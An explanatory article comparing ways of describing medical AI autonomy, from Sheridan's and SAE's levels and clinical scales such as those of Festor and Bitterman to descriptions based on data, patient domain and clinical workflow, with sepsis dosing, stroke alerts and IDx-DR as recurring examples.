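# How autonomy is defined for medical AI: levels of control, or data, domain and workflow

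## What autonomy means for a medical AI system

The autonomy of a medical AI system is the degree to which it makes decisions or takes actions in a patient's care by itself. Some systems check prescriptions or read scans, and others adjust a drug infusion as it runs. People who write about these systems often rank them on an autonomy scale, an ordered list of levels like the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Another approach describes a system by its operating conditions: the data it receives, the patients and task it serves (its domain), and its place in clinical work (its workflow).

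Both descriptions fit the AI Clinician, a research program for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It calculates how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, a patient should get. *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways a hospital could use such a program. The program can recommend a dose to clinicians, who may ignore it and could work without the program. It can also change the dose itself while a doctor continually checks, or do so with nobody watching and call a human when it is uncertain. The calculation could be the same in each case, with only the division of control between program and doctor changing.

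The other description covers the conditions under which the system's calculation is reliable. A program trained on adults' records has learned little about children. If the latest blood pressure reading is missing, the recommended dose may be wrong, and if the recommendation arrives after the nurse has changed the infusion, it may be useless. A level on a scale does not include this information. Festor and colleagues accept this and hold that a level is meaningful only for a given environment and task. They compare a machine that mows a lawn badly with a car that drifts out of its lane on the motorway.

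### Automation and autonomy

Automation usually means carrying out a task that somebody has specified, and autonomy means choosing what to do. Sources draw the boundary in different places, and some don't draw one. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as any function that a device performs independently and that a human used to perform, which would include much of medical AI. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) uses a much narrower definition, in which an automated system follows rules that allow no deviation and an operator makes any decisions the rules do not cover.

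Festor and colleagues consider a system autonomous once it stops working to a precise human specification. They contrast the AI Clinician with prototype machines that control sedation during surgery. The anaesthetist sets a target drug level in the patient's brain, and the machine continuously adjusts the flow to reach it while the anaesthetist watches and can take over.

The AI Clinician has no agreed numerical target, because doctors still debate both the doses and the targets in sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns a strategy for a series of decisions by maximising an expected total reward. The program learned from doctors' past treatment decisions, with the aim of improving on them. People still shape such a system, because researchers must decide whether the reward reflects an immediate effect, such as a change in blood pressure, or the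 patient's outcome weeks later. The boundary of autonomy therefore depends on how precise the instructions are, and many products will fall near it.

A British report, the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), looks at who makes the final decision. A diagnostic tool whose findings a clinician must confirm is not autonomous on this view, however it learned to produce them. The AI Clinician on a screen would therefore not be autonomous. Festor and colleagues, however, want reinforcement-learning systems of this kind regarded as autonomous because they have the potential to intervene on patients. Nobody here disagrees about what the program does, only about the word. (The centre also reported that no health care system was yet operating autonomously in a complex environment. That is out of date: software in Utah now renews some prescriptions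 without a physician.)

Engineers of self-driving cars dropped the term "autonomous". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2018) gives several reasons. Robotics researchers had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but in casual use it came to mean the same as "automated". Some writers used it only for full automation, while others applied it to every level. In law, autonomy means self-governance, but even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and its user's commands. The standard also strongly discourages the word "control", because it has different technical, legal and popular meanings, and recommends stating who performs which part of the task.

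### From one ladder to four

The best-known early scale came from underwater engineering. In the 1970s human divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot to replace them. Engineers worked on remotely operated vehicles in which a person and a computer divided the job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the ways of dividing it and proposed ten levels. In the condensed form that later authors usually cite, they run as follows:

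1. The human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
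9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

A system that displays a recommended dose is at level 4. A pump that changes the dose and then notifies the doctor is at level 7. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human learns afterwards, which matters in a hospital because a doctor cannot correct a change she doesn't know about. The levels do not specify the task, so level 7 could apply to a pump delivering saline or to one delivering a drug that is keeping the patient alive.

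In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that he and Verplank had wanted the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replied that he and Verplank had not intended them as design guidance.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gave each its own level of automation, from low to high. They also argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply relieving them of work.

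Scoring the stages separately changes how the two dosing machines compare. The sedation machine measures the patient's brain activity and adjusts the drug, so it scores high on gathering information and on acting, but the anaesthetist makes the main decision by setting the target. The AI Clinician scores high on analysis and fairly high on deciding, but zero on acting, because it shows its advice on a screen and a human sets the pump. The sedation machine ranks higher on a single scale, and Festor and colleagues put it one level above a program that only displays advice, even though the AI Clinician has a larger part in choosing the treatment.

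### Driving levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its J3016 standard in 2014. *Taxonomy and Definitions*, the April 2021 revision, sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels depend on how the "dynamic driving task" is divided between the driver and the system. This task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination. The levels also depend on who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In medicine, the person who takes over is the backup decision-maker.

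| Level | Who steers and sets the speed | Who watches the road | Who is the backup | Stated conditions only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, when the system asks | Yes |
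| 4, high | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full | System | System | System | No |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, reproduces the J3016 definition and gives examples such as the surroundings, the geographical area, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A driving feature works as designed only when all of its conditions hold.

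In the 2018 edition of its driving automation standard, SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and the conditions it operates in are conceptually independent, and that the standard combines them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature below level 5 therefore needs both its level and its domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for. For example, airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, but a level 3 system that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

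J3016 has other limits that carry over to medicine. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no complete set of tests can verify it, so the level reflects design intent. It also does not indicate how safe the system is. Levels are based on the roles people are expected to play, so a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver. Similarly, a doctor who approves every recommended dose without reading it does not change the system's level.

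A stated domain also places requirements on the system. According to University of York guidance on assuring such vehicles, the car must operate safely within its stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then either return control to a driver or reach a safe state. Returning control is a handover, the transfer of a case or task from the system to a human, including when it happens, who takes over and what information they receive. Under ISO and SAE International's joint edition of the *Taxonomy and definitions* (2021), a level 3 car is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the human to step in.

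This problem is harder in hospitals than on the road. The doctor the system calls may be with another patient, and Festor and colleagues require only that the doctor's delay stay within an acceptable range for the application. A car in trouble can usually pull over and stop, but a pump that stops delivering a vasopressor could seriously endanger a patient whose blood pressure depends on it.

### Terms from medicine

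In medicine, the closest equivalent of the operational design domain is the intended use, the manufacturer's formal statement of what a device does, which patients it is for, and who should use it. A dosing program's intended use might be to recommend vasopressor doses to intensive care doctors treating adults with sepsis. Like a driving level, the intended use is declared by the manufacturer, and actual use can come to differ from it. Specifying the intended patients also doesn't ensure that the software can recognise patients outside that group.

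Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, alerts or recommendations and leaves the decision to the clinician. One of the National Engineering Policy Centre's examples is Brainomix's e-Stroke, which interprets brain scans of people with a suspected stroke to help guide their treatment. Such products would fall outside SAE International's levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn the driver, because a warning does not change the driver's role. Scales written for medicine do include systems that only advise, usually near the bottom.

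Decision support can change how clinicians work, even though it leaves their role intact on paper. The change can go in two opposite directions. Clinicians may tend to accept a system's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, or to ignore alerts after receiving too many that do not matter, which is called alert fatigue. In either case, the doctor may be formally in charge without really checking the system's output.

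How far people should trust an alert depends partly on its positive predictive value, the share of a system's positive findings or alerts that are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital writes 10,000 prescriptions and 100 of them contain a dangerous dose. A checking program catches 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe prescriptions, which makes 495 false alarms. The positive predictive value is

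90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

Eleven of every thirteen alerts are false, so doctors may understandably start clicking past them. In a unit where 1,000 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, the same program with the same error rates would catch 900 and wrongly flag 450, raising the positive predictive value to 900 / 1,350, or about 67%. An alert is worth more in this unit because more of the prescriptions are dangerous, even though the software and its level on any autonomy scale are unchanged.

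### Six questions for any system

Six questions bring the two descriptions together. The first three concern control, and the others concern operating conditions.

- **Who acts?** With the AI Clinician on a screen, a clinician sets the dose. If the program drives the pump, the program does.
- **Who monitors?** This means a particular person with the time and the information to notice an error. A doctor who could in principle open the record is a weaker safeguard than one who is watching the infusion.
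- **Who is the backup decision-maker?** The answer should include how the handover happens, how long it takes, and what happens to the patient in the meantime.
- **What data does the system receive?** A dosing program may depend on laboratory results that are hours old, or on readings that one hospital records and another does not.
- **Which patients and which task?** Recommending a vasopressor dose for an adult with sepsis is a different task from recommending one for a child, or for an adult who is bleeding.
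- **Where in the workflow does the output arrive?** A warning that appears while the doctor is writing the order can prevent the dose. The same warning an hour later may reach a pharmacist, or a nurse who has already given the drug.

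## Scales that rank medical AI by control

The simplest autonomy scale in medicine separates assistive software, which helps a clinician decide, from autonomous software, which decides without one. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak found this too coarse. In *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, a 2020 comment in The Lancet Digital Health, they proposed five levels modelled on the levels of driving automation. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary on a Harvard website, describes their scale as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

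### From showing data to working alone

Bitterman and colleagues set a system's level by three things: who watches for medical events and responds to them, who the backup decision-maker is, and how specific the medical domain, health system and patient population are. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list the five levels by name. Read alongside the driving levels, they amount to this:

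1. Data presentation: the software displays or highlights information, and the clinician interprets it.
2. Clinical decision support: the software offers an assessment or recommendation, and the clinician decides.
3. Conditional automation: the software responds by itself, with a clinician as backup.
4. High automation: the software does without a clinician as backup, but only for a particular task and population.
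5. Full automation: the software does the same in any medical setting.

Bitterman and colleagues thought level 5 was unlikely to be safe in the near term, because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for every new domain and population.

Festor and colleagues also have five levels, but they start at zero. They illustrate each one with a program that doses a drug.

| Level | What happens to the dose | Who makes the final decision and bears responsibility |
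|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard care, no AI | Human |
| 1 | Clinicians can see the program's recommendation | Human |
| 2 | The program changes the dose while doctors continually check | Human |
| 3 | The program changes the dose unwatched and alerts a human when it is highly uncertain | AI |
| 4 | The program changes the dose with no human backup | AI |

Level 0, standard care, gives evaluators a baseline because a program is meant to improve on it. At level 3, continuous monitoring stops and responsibility moves to the AI. The program must therefore detect when its output may be wrong, because it will never call the doctor if it assigns high confidence to a wrong output. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt to the patient and gradually reduce breathing support. In 2021, they considered level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing and doubted that anyone should want it in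 health care.

*Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2021) classifies systems differently, into three types. Conventional systems take in patient data and give the clinician a statement to consider. Integrative systems request and gather the data themselves, show the clinician the result and write it into the patient's record. Fully automated systems make the decision without a clinician. The integrative type covers a possibility that Festor and colleagues leave out, that a doctor may still make the decision but no longer choose the information behind it.

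Braun and colleagues then judge all three types by "meaningful human control", which requires that people keep authority over important choices such as treatment and that the software remain an aid. This is a minimum requirement and does not rank systems. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed the literature and found no robust version of the concept for health care, so a hospital could not yet use it to decide whether a doctor who approves forty recommendations an hour is in control.

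### Classes taken from product labels

Those proposals describe what systems could do. Lyell, Coiera and colleagues looked at products on the market for *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had no way to search its database for machine learning, so the researchers found 137 candidates through an internet search. Of these, 49 devices met their criteria, with 59 approvals between them up to February 2020. Two researchers independently read what each approval said about the device's use and sorted the devices into three classes:

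- Assistive (23 devices): the clinician must confirm or approve what the device provides. An example is software that marks possible cancers on breast scans.
- Autonomous information (12 devices): the device supplies a finding that clinicians can use in a decision, such as a measurement of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat.
- Autonomous decision (14 devices): the device makes the decision for its task, and a clinician or the device itself can act on it. Most of these sort scans by urgency.

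The two readers agreed almost perfectly on the class, with a correlation of 0.97. They agreed less well (0.70) on which stage of human thinking each device automated, from gathering information to acting. The class is easier to assign partly because it depends heavily on the wording of the approval. Of the six products that reported whether a patient had a disease, five were classed as assistive. The sixth, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, was classed as making an autonomous decision.

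A manufacturer could therefore move a product from one class to another by adding a sentence telling clinicians to confirm the result. Lyell and colleagues suggest that such sentences may come from laws about who can diagnose or from worries about liability. They warn against treating them as evidence about whether a device is trustworthy. They studied only intended use, not how clinicians used the devices.

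The newer figures do not show products becoming more autonomous. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) covers 104 devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023, of which 52% were assistive, 27% autonomous information and 21% autonomous decision. The shares in the earlier sample of 49 devices were 47%, 24% and 29%. That sample is so small that the apparent fall in autonomous decisions could easily be chance. Both samples are also too old to describe the products of late 2026.

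### One stroke alert on six scales

Stroke-alert software examines brain scans as they arrive from the scanner and notifies a specialist if it detects a possible blocked artery. The specialist then looks at the scan and decides on treatment. The table below shows where these alerts fall on different scales, including a four-level scale that *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used to sort clinical trials. Festor and colleagues and Lyell and colleagues placed stroke alerts themselves. The other placements are based on the published definitions.

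| Scale | Where the stroke alert belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Level 1, the lowest with any AI | It only supports the clinician's decision |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Probably level 2 of 5 | The software watches, the clinician responds |
| Lyell and colleagues | Autonomous decision, the highest class | Nobody approves the alert before it goes out |
| Braun and colleagues | Between conventional and integrative | It collects the scan itself, but a clinician decides |
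| Rokach | Level 2 or 3 of 4 | The definitions of both levels mention alerts |
| SAE International's driving levels | Nowhere | They exclude systems that only warn |

The same product is at the bottom of one scale and the top of another because the scales rate different tasks. Festor and colleagues rate the software on treating the patient, where it only advises. Lyell and colleagues rate it on choosing which scan a specialist should see first, which it does by itself. The FDA's documents for one such product, ContaCT, list the risks when it chooses wrongly, which are that a missed stroke delays care and that a false alarm pushes other patients back in the queue.

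The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2021) puts a system that reads scans alone and asks for human help in complex cases at level 4. Festor and colleagues put the same arrangement at level 3, and Bitterman and colleagues also put a system with a clinician as backup at level 3. A hospital that requires extra testing "from level 4 upwards" would need to name the scale it is using.

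People can interpret the same scale differently. The review *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* rates IDx-DR as full automation and draws on the argument of Bitterman and colleagues. But their level 5, full automation, covers any medical setting, and IDx-DR looks for one disease in one group of patients, so it fits their definition of high automation better. The reviewers seem to have used "full" to mean that no doctor reads the image, as most people would.

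### What people want from a level

A regulator could use levels to decide how much evidence to demand. Festor and colleagues start from the general safety engineering principle that more complex and autonomous systems need stricter safety requirements. Bitterman and colleagues ask for substantial evidence even at the lowest level. They say developers should test every system on data that reflect the intended patients, and then in a closely supervised clinical pilot, because a program that works well on stored data still has to work with other software and busy users. A system meant to work alone should first go through safety testing as an assistant.

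That sequence is sensible, but a trial of an assistive system measures the doctor and the program together. If the doctor catches a fifth of the program's errors, the results will be better than the program would achieve alone, and if false alarms distract the doctor, they may be worse.

A low level is also weak evidence of low risk. Festor and colleagues say that a level 1 system can have fairly modest requirements, because its failure should have little effect on how well clinicians decide. This holds only if clinicians keep thinking for themselves. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people affected by automation bias looked for less information and gave it less thought. Greater accuracy made the bias more common, so clinicians with more accurate software may be less prepared for its mistakes. The FDA also warned that users of OsteoDetect, an assistive program that looks for fractures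 on X-rays, may rely too much on a negative result and miss a fracture they would otherwise have found.

Levels could also help decide who is liable when a patient is harmed. For assistive systems, Bitterman and colleagues hold the clinician liable, since the clinician makes the judgement. For autonomous systems, they cite the American Medical Association, which wants developers to be liable. At level 3, liability depends on whether the software caused the error directly or the clinician made it after stepping in as backup. That may be hard to establish when both contributed, for example if a dosing program hands over a patient whose blood pressure has been falling for ten minutes and the doctor then picks the wrong dose.

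Verdicchio and Perin object to any division of liability between a clinician and a developer. They describe software that finds malformations on MRI scans by measuring the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A malformation could be missed because of a faulty scanner or the program that cleans up the image. Adjusting the image to match a standard brain could hide the malformation, or the researchers who chose the measurements could have left out the one that mattered. The classifying software could malfunction, or a clinician could wrongly overrule a correct result. Different people are responsible in each case, though the software's level is the same. Verdicchio and Perin also deny that a machine can bear responsibility, because it has no awareness of its decisions as its own. On that view, the "AI" in the right-hand column for levels 3 and 4 of the dosing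 scale has to stand for the people and companies behind it.

Verdicchio and Perin suggest a rule that does not depend on levels. A doctor may rely on a system, much as a surgeon relies on the rest of the team, until there are concrete signs that something is wrong. The doctor then has a duty to contradict the system. One such sign is that someone is using the system outside its authorised scope, which is a fact about operating conditions. They admit that a doctor may have to check the output to notice the signs, and reliance was supposed to save that effort.

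The people who work with a system might also use its level to learn their role. On the dosing scale, a doctor must keep watching at level 2 and be reachable at level 3. This is probably the most practical use of the levels, but it is only a start, because a doctor who has not set a vasopressor dose by hand for a year is a poor backup even if the protocol gives her that role. Bitterman and colleagues expect clinicians to lose skills and attention as software takes over, and suggest simulated failures for practice and built-in alerts to keep them engaged.

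### Operating conditions inside the scales

Bitterman and colleagues use three criteria to set a level, but only two concern control. The third, the breadth of the domain, health system and population, describes where a system works. Levels 4 and 5 on their scale differ only in breadth, since the software has the same authority in both. The scale takes this mixture of control and breadth from the driving levels.

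Festor and colleagues leave conditions out of their levels. This is tidier, but their table then needs a description of the environment and task beside it. For example, if a hospital moves a dosing program from adults to children, the program stays at level 2 as long as doctors still watch continuously, even if all the evidence for its safety came from adults.

Newer proposals try to reintroduce the conditions under which a system operates. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) gives every level a "clinical operating domain", adapted from the operational design domain of the driving standard. It covers the setting, the type of patient and procedure, the imaging available, the reasons not to use the system, and how long a mistake remains reversible. Reversibility matters in dentistry because an error in planning orthodontic aligners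 carries a different risk from an error in drilling bone, even if the software has the same freedom in both. The framework also rates each function separately, so one product can have several levels.

Bitterman and colleagues, like the driving engineers, put no limits on where a system works at the highest level. Shujaat's highest level has the tightest limits of all, and his example is a hypothetical dental unit for remote areas. Both choices are defensible. People are most likely to let a machine work alone where they have restricted the situations it can encounter, but "level 5" then means nearly opposite things in two frameworks with the same origin. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has yet tested his framework empirically.

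Other papers describe a system in several parts instead of giving it a single number. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* pairs autonomy levels with separate risk tiers. These descriptions are more accurate than a single number but harder to fit in a headline or a procurement form.

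### The wider argument over levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had reached similar conclusions years earlier. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. Its task force thought that levels focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together, and wrongly suggested that a vehicle stays at one level throughout a mission. A single level can also misdescribe a hospital system. A dosing program may adjust an infusion by itself for an hour, ask for approval when the patient deteriorates, and only display advice after a sensor fails.

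In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, which is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, which is the freedom to choose what to do. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. In medicine, the dangerous combination is freedom without ability, as in a program that is allowed to change any patient's dose but performs reliably only in adults with complete laboratory results. Someone who knows only the program's level of autonomy knows what it is allowed to do, but would also need to know about the data and the patients to judge its ability.

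In 2018, the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making published another debate over whether to keep levels of automation. David Kaber, who had developed a well-known set of levels with Mica Endsley in the 1990s, questioned the assumptions behind such frameworks and called for models that better predict how people perform with automation. Endsley replied that the level of automation remains a key design choice because it affects people's workload and how well they understand what is going on. She treated it as one of several choices, along with when control should pass between human and machine.

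Endsley's defence is convincing for a designer comparing two versions of the same system. If a hospital is choosing between a dosing program that waits for approval and one that acts unless a nurse objects, the patients, data and drug are the same, and the level describes exactly what differs. The level is much less useful to a regulator comparing a dosing program with a scan reader, because almost everything else differs too.

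Researchers also struggle to assign levels from published descriptions. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a 2024 systematic review, covered 43 studies of health care software. The reviewers could place only 24 of them on Sheridan's scale, with three at level 4, ten at level 5 and eleven at level 7.

### Six trials or 184

The largest attempt to apply a scale is Rokach's analysis of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical trials. He identified 8,532 trials involving AI up to the end of April 2026. The registry has no field for autonomy, so he used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to infer each trial's level from its free-text description. At level 1 the system runs silently and does not affect care. At level 2 it advises clinicians, at level 3 it is part of the workflow, and at level 4 it can change treatment without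 a human approving each change.

Rokach also had the trials sorted by maturity, on a five-stage scale that runs from tests on old data to "semi-autonomous clinical operation". He defined that last stage by reference to level 4 of the autonomy scale, so the two should contain the same number of trials. However, the last stage had 6 trials and level 4 had 184.

He attributes the gap to inconsistent free-text labelling in the source data and considers 184 the more reliable estimate. About 125 of the 184 trials tested closed-loop insulin delivery, in which a device measures glucose and adjusts the insulin by itself. On the maturity ladder, however, only three endocrinology trials are classed as semi-autonomous, while 52% of the specialty's 579 trials are classed as interventional decision support. Many of the missing insulin trials are probably in the second group. An insulin pump trial is an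 interventional trial of a machine that acts alone, so a classifier that must choose one stage could reasonably pick either.

The higher count is still approximate. The groups of level 4 trials that Rokach lists add up to about 165. His level 2 is also wider than its name suggests, since it has a subclass for systems whose output directly triggers a clinical action with no required human review. Some trials counted as advisory may therefore involve systems that most readers would call autonomous. Semi-autonomous systems are rare by either count, at 0.07% or 2.2% of the trials, but the thirtyfold difference between the counts would hide most trends.

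The 184 trials are alike in the data their systems use as well as in their level. Apart from the insulin devices, they include about ten trials of anaesthesia or sedation, about ten of breathing support or oxygen, and a handful of blood pressure control. Rokach points out that in such cases the machine can use a stable physiological signal as continuous feedback. One randomised trial gives the machine more control than most, with a reinforcement-learning program setting the dose of a sedative during surgical abortions and no anaesthetist involved in the dosing decisions. That program also relies on continuous vital signs and measurements of sedation depth. In this registry, the kind of data a system receives largely explains how much control researchers have been willing to give it.

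## Descriptions based on data, domain and workflow

Software that looks for cancer on breast scans can be described narrowly or broadly. In the narrow description, the software receives images and outputs a probability of cancer. The broad description covers the whole screening service: the X-ray machine and its operator, the software that stores and sends the images, the rule that decides which scans go to a radiologist, and the clinic that calls women back for a biopsy.

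The choice of boundary determines what counts as a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software correctly marks 60 women a week as needing a biopsy, but the clinic can do only 40. The queue grows by 20 women a week, some of whom have cancer. This is a failure on the broad description but not on the narrow one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that a correct recommendation can still cause harm if it overwhelms the capacity for referrals, or if clinicians have no time to check it. A wrong output may also cause no harm, because a clinician may catch it before it affects anyone.

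Autonomy scales also depend on a boundary, which is why the stroke alert ranked so differently across scales. People who favour descriptions based on data, domain and workflow want developers to state the boundary at the start and draw it widely.

### The intervention ensemble

A drug can help, do nothing or kill, depending on the disease, the dose, the schedule and the patient. Research ethicists, including the philosopher Alex John London, use the term "intervention ensemble" for the drug together with everything that governs its effect. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, including London, apply the idea to medical AI in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023). They want developers to identify the knowledge and practices a model needs around it, and then to test the whole ensemble against the alternatives.

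Their main reason is that accurate tools often don't help patients. They cite a review in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. Cancer-detection software can find abnormalities reliably, but many are benign, so it may lead to more anxiety and tests.

McCradden and colleagues list six elements of an ensemble and apply them to IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

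| Element | What it specifies | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | How the system should benefit patients or the health service | Earlier detection outside eye clinics, and so earlier treatment |
| Task and outcome | What the system does and how its output enters care | A positive result means referral to an eye specialist, a negative one means a later repeat scan |
| Performance threshold | How good it must be, compared with the alternatives | Comparison with ophthalmologists' accuracy in earlier studies |
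| Performance across groups | Whether it works equally well for different patients | Similar by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Use parameters and limits | Where it works and where it degrades | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, a standard camera, staff with four hours' training |
| Monitoring | How anyone would notice that it has got worse | No published account found |

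The six items do not include a level of autonomy, but "task and outcome" covers the division of work between person and machine as part of how the output enters care. IDx-DR would rank high on most autonomy scales, and its rank would not depend on the information in the right-hand column.

The column has gaps. The main trial compared the system's findings with those of an expert panel, but did not follow patients to see whether they reached a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight. McCradden and colleagues found no plan for monitoring the system in use. They note that its algorithm is "locked", meaning that it does not change with new patient data. This is only partly reassuring, since a locked algorithm can still perform worse if the cameras or the patients change.

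McCradden and colleagues value AI systems that can explain their outputs, as many writers on medical AI do, but consider explanations neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown when those drugs work. On this view, a clinician mainly needs to know when a tool works well, when it doesn't, and whether it is better than the alternatives.

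### Authority as one dimension of eight

Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, propose a much more detailed description. Their Clinical World Model treats care as an interaction between patients, providers and an "ecosystem" of services, data and devices. Any claim about what an AI system can do must give a value on eight dimensions:

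- the patient's condition
- the phase of care, from identifying risk to long-term follow-up
- the setting, such as an emergency department or the patient's home
- the role of the health worker whom the system supports
- the task
- whom the system addresses: a provider, a patient, both together, or an institution
- the point at which it enters their reasoning, from gathering information to acting
- its assigned authority

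Authority has three values. In monitoring, the system observes and gives feedback without influencing the current decision. In augmentation, its output is one input to a human's reasoning. In automation, its output replaces the human's reasoning at that point, and people check it afterwards.

Authority is assigned to each claim rather than to the product as a whole. Safavi-Naini and colleagues give the example of a patient with a history of irregular heartbeat who wears a recording patch. The system collects the signal and picks out its features by itself. When it sorts an abnormal rhythm by urgency, it only informs the clinician. It asks the patient about symptoms and medication, and it needs a clinician's confirmation before it sends an ambulance. They count at least seven combinations of the eight values and all three kinds of authority in this one product, so a single level would describe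 most of it incorrectly.

The number of combinations is enormous. The framework uses 1,918 conditions, 7 phases, 12 settings, 58 tasks and 86 roles, which gives

1,918 × 7 × 12 × 58 × 86 ≈ 804 million

clinical situations. Four audiences, seven points of entry and three kinds of authority make 84 ways for the AI to take part, and the total comes to about 67.5 billion. Many combinations make no clinical sense, but the remainder is still vast.

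Safavi-Naini and colleagues conclude that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success in another, which is too strong as a general rule. Good results on a hospital ward are surely some evidence about the same hospital's outpatient clinic, and doctors routinely extrapolate from drug trials in this way. The grid also has no dimension for the patient's age or the make of the scanner, both of which matter. If a dosing program moved from adults to children, the grid would reflect the change only indirectly, for example if paediatricians became its users.

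### Data

A description of the data should state which inputs the system needs, what equipment produces them, how old they may be, and what happens when one is missing. It should also state what the developers trained the system to predict, which may differ from what its users want to know. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a program that used health care spending as a stand-in for patients' need for care and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Closer supervision would not have corrected this unless the supervisors knew about the substitution.

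The instruments that collect the data matter as well. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. A machine that adjusts breathing support using these readings would give some patients too little oxygen, however well its algorithm worked. A nurse who approved each change using the same readings could make the same mistake.

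Data can also change after a hospital has tested a system. McCradden and colleagues use the term "distribution shift" for when inputs stop resembling those on which the developers trained and tested the model. New scanners, updates to record software, seasonal diseases and new treatment guidelines can cause it. In an example that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, the US Veterans Health Administration used a model nationally, and the model's positive predictive value fell over time as false positives rose.

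### Domain

A description of the domain should name the intended patients and task, as well as the patients and tasks for which nobody has shown that the system works. A system can do well on average but poorly in a particular group. BoneXpert, a program that estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray, performs well overall, but McCradden and colleagues cite a study in which it made more errors with girls living in India. They also mention a program for detecting hip fractures that was less accurate when the bone or joint was already abnormal.

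A change of domain can also lower the positive predictive value, as with the prescription alerts. In the IDx-DR trial, where about 24% of the patients had the eye disease, the positive predictive value was 73%. In a clinic where only 8% had it, the same error rates would give about 43%, so an eye specialist used to finding the disease in about three out of four referred patients would find it in fewer than half.

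### Workflow

A description of the workflow should include who receives the output, when they receive it, what else they are doing, and what has to happen next. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies of decision software in realistic clinical settings and proposes eight dimensions for describing how people and software combine. Control is one of them, and others include how much of the person's task the software covers and how often the two interact.

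Whether advice is useful can depend on how much of the task it covers. In one of the studies, clinicians had to choose among seven types of skin lesion. Software that told them only whether a lesion was malignant helped less than support with the whole choice. How often a program is used depends on the place. An eye-screening clinic might use a program that reads retinal photographs at every appointment, while a general practice might use it only occasionally, so its staff would have less chance to learn what a bad photograph looks like.

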